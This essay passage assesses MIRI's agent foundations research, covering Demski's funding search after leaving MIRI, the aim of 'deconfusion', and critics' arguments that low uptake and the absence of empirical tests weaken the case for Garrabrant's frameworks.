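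In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had since been applying for grants and jobs. He hadn't yet secured any funding, so he set up a Patreon page where people could pay for his work directly. He didn't expect it to become his main source of income, but he would have preferred that to justifying his research in repeated grant applications.

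Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski to carry on with roughly the same research. He planned to do so, but wanted to work more openly because secret research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He wrote that there had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but he never knew what. He now planned to post more on the forums, open some of his research calls to the public and perhaps write academic papers.

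The team didn't regroup at a new organisation. The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received relatively little. Someone involved said that individuals would probably have to keep applying for funding separately. He hoped that a more structured organisation would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and turn it into one.

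Garrabrant became a co-author of *Factored space models* that December. Demski and his colleagues published *Understanding Trust* in 2025. Garrabrant doesn't seem to have published a fifth framework by late 2026.

The loss of MIRI's support can't explain why so few people used the frameworks before 2024. The work continued without it, and both of these papers are aimed more directly at readers outside the old circle than many earlier posts were. The loss may matter more for people who haven't entered the field yet. An established researcher can live on small grants and donations for a while, but a newcomer has nowhere obvious to apply, which is a reason to expect low uptake in future.

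### Is counting users the right test?

According to MIRI, its researchers were trying to become less confused, and counting users doesn't measure that. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A child may accept that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and then wonder why subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 equal to 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about such things. Students today can avoid the mistake because later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, worked out better concepts.

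Soares thought logical induction had achieved something similar on a small scale. A few years earlier, MIRI's researchers couldn't write down even an impractical method for giving mathematical statements sensible probabilities, and now they could. He cared less about the particular algorithm than about what they had learned by finding it.

This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that engineers don't run logical inductors. But uptake still matters, because Soares also expected good concepts to spread eventually. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which few people needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the ideas into equations. He wrote that MIRI's findings would have to reach the people who build AI to be useful. In 2018 it was too early to expect that. Eight years later, low uptake is stronger evidence against the work, especially since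 MIRI thought the need was urgent.

The best evidence for his view would be a researcher outside the circle who learned one of the frameworks and then stopped making a mistake that others still made. The researcher wouldn't have to use the framework's notation, but someone would have to trace the improvement to the framework. His view would also gain support if one of these ideas solved a problem that outsiders had already stated in their own terms. *Factored space models* comes closest, because causality researchers can check its argument about variables that determine one another.

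Most of the other evidence comes from insiders. In MIRI's 2020 update, Demski said that some of his recent posts reflected an important shift in perspective, and that you could see one of them as just an explanation of logical induction. A MIRI employee has since claimed that many of the team's ideas became foundational to broader discussions of agency in AI, but he didn't give examples. These reports show that colleagues found the work useful, but not whether it made them less confused or only gave them a shared vocabulary.

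Altair thinks we lack understanding rather than data. He thinks the answers to his questions follow from what we already know, much as a set of axioms determines whether a conjecture is true. He points out that Alan Turing didn't need experiments to develop the theory of computation in 1936.

In a long reply under Altair's post, a critic argued that this example is misleading because we remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic said that agent foundations researchers could test their ideas on humans and current AI models, and that if a theory doesn't help us understand either, we have little reason to trust it on more powerful systems. Another commenter answered that Einstein's thought experiments and Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of hereditary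 material also came from thinking rather than new data. The critic replied that scientists accepted such ideas only after checking them against experiments.

Historically, useful concepts have sometimes come before the evidence for them. But a researcher can feel less confused and still be wrong, so the critic is right to ask for some outside check. He proposed that a good theory of agency should let us identify in which respects a human being behaves like an agent and in which they don't. None of Garrabrant's four frameworks can do this yet. For example, a researcher can use a Cartesian frame to model even the weather as an agent.
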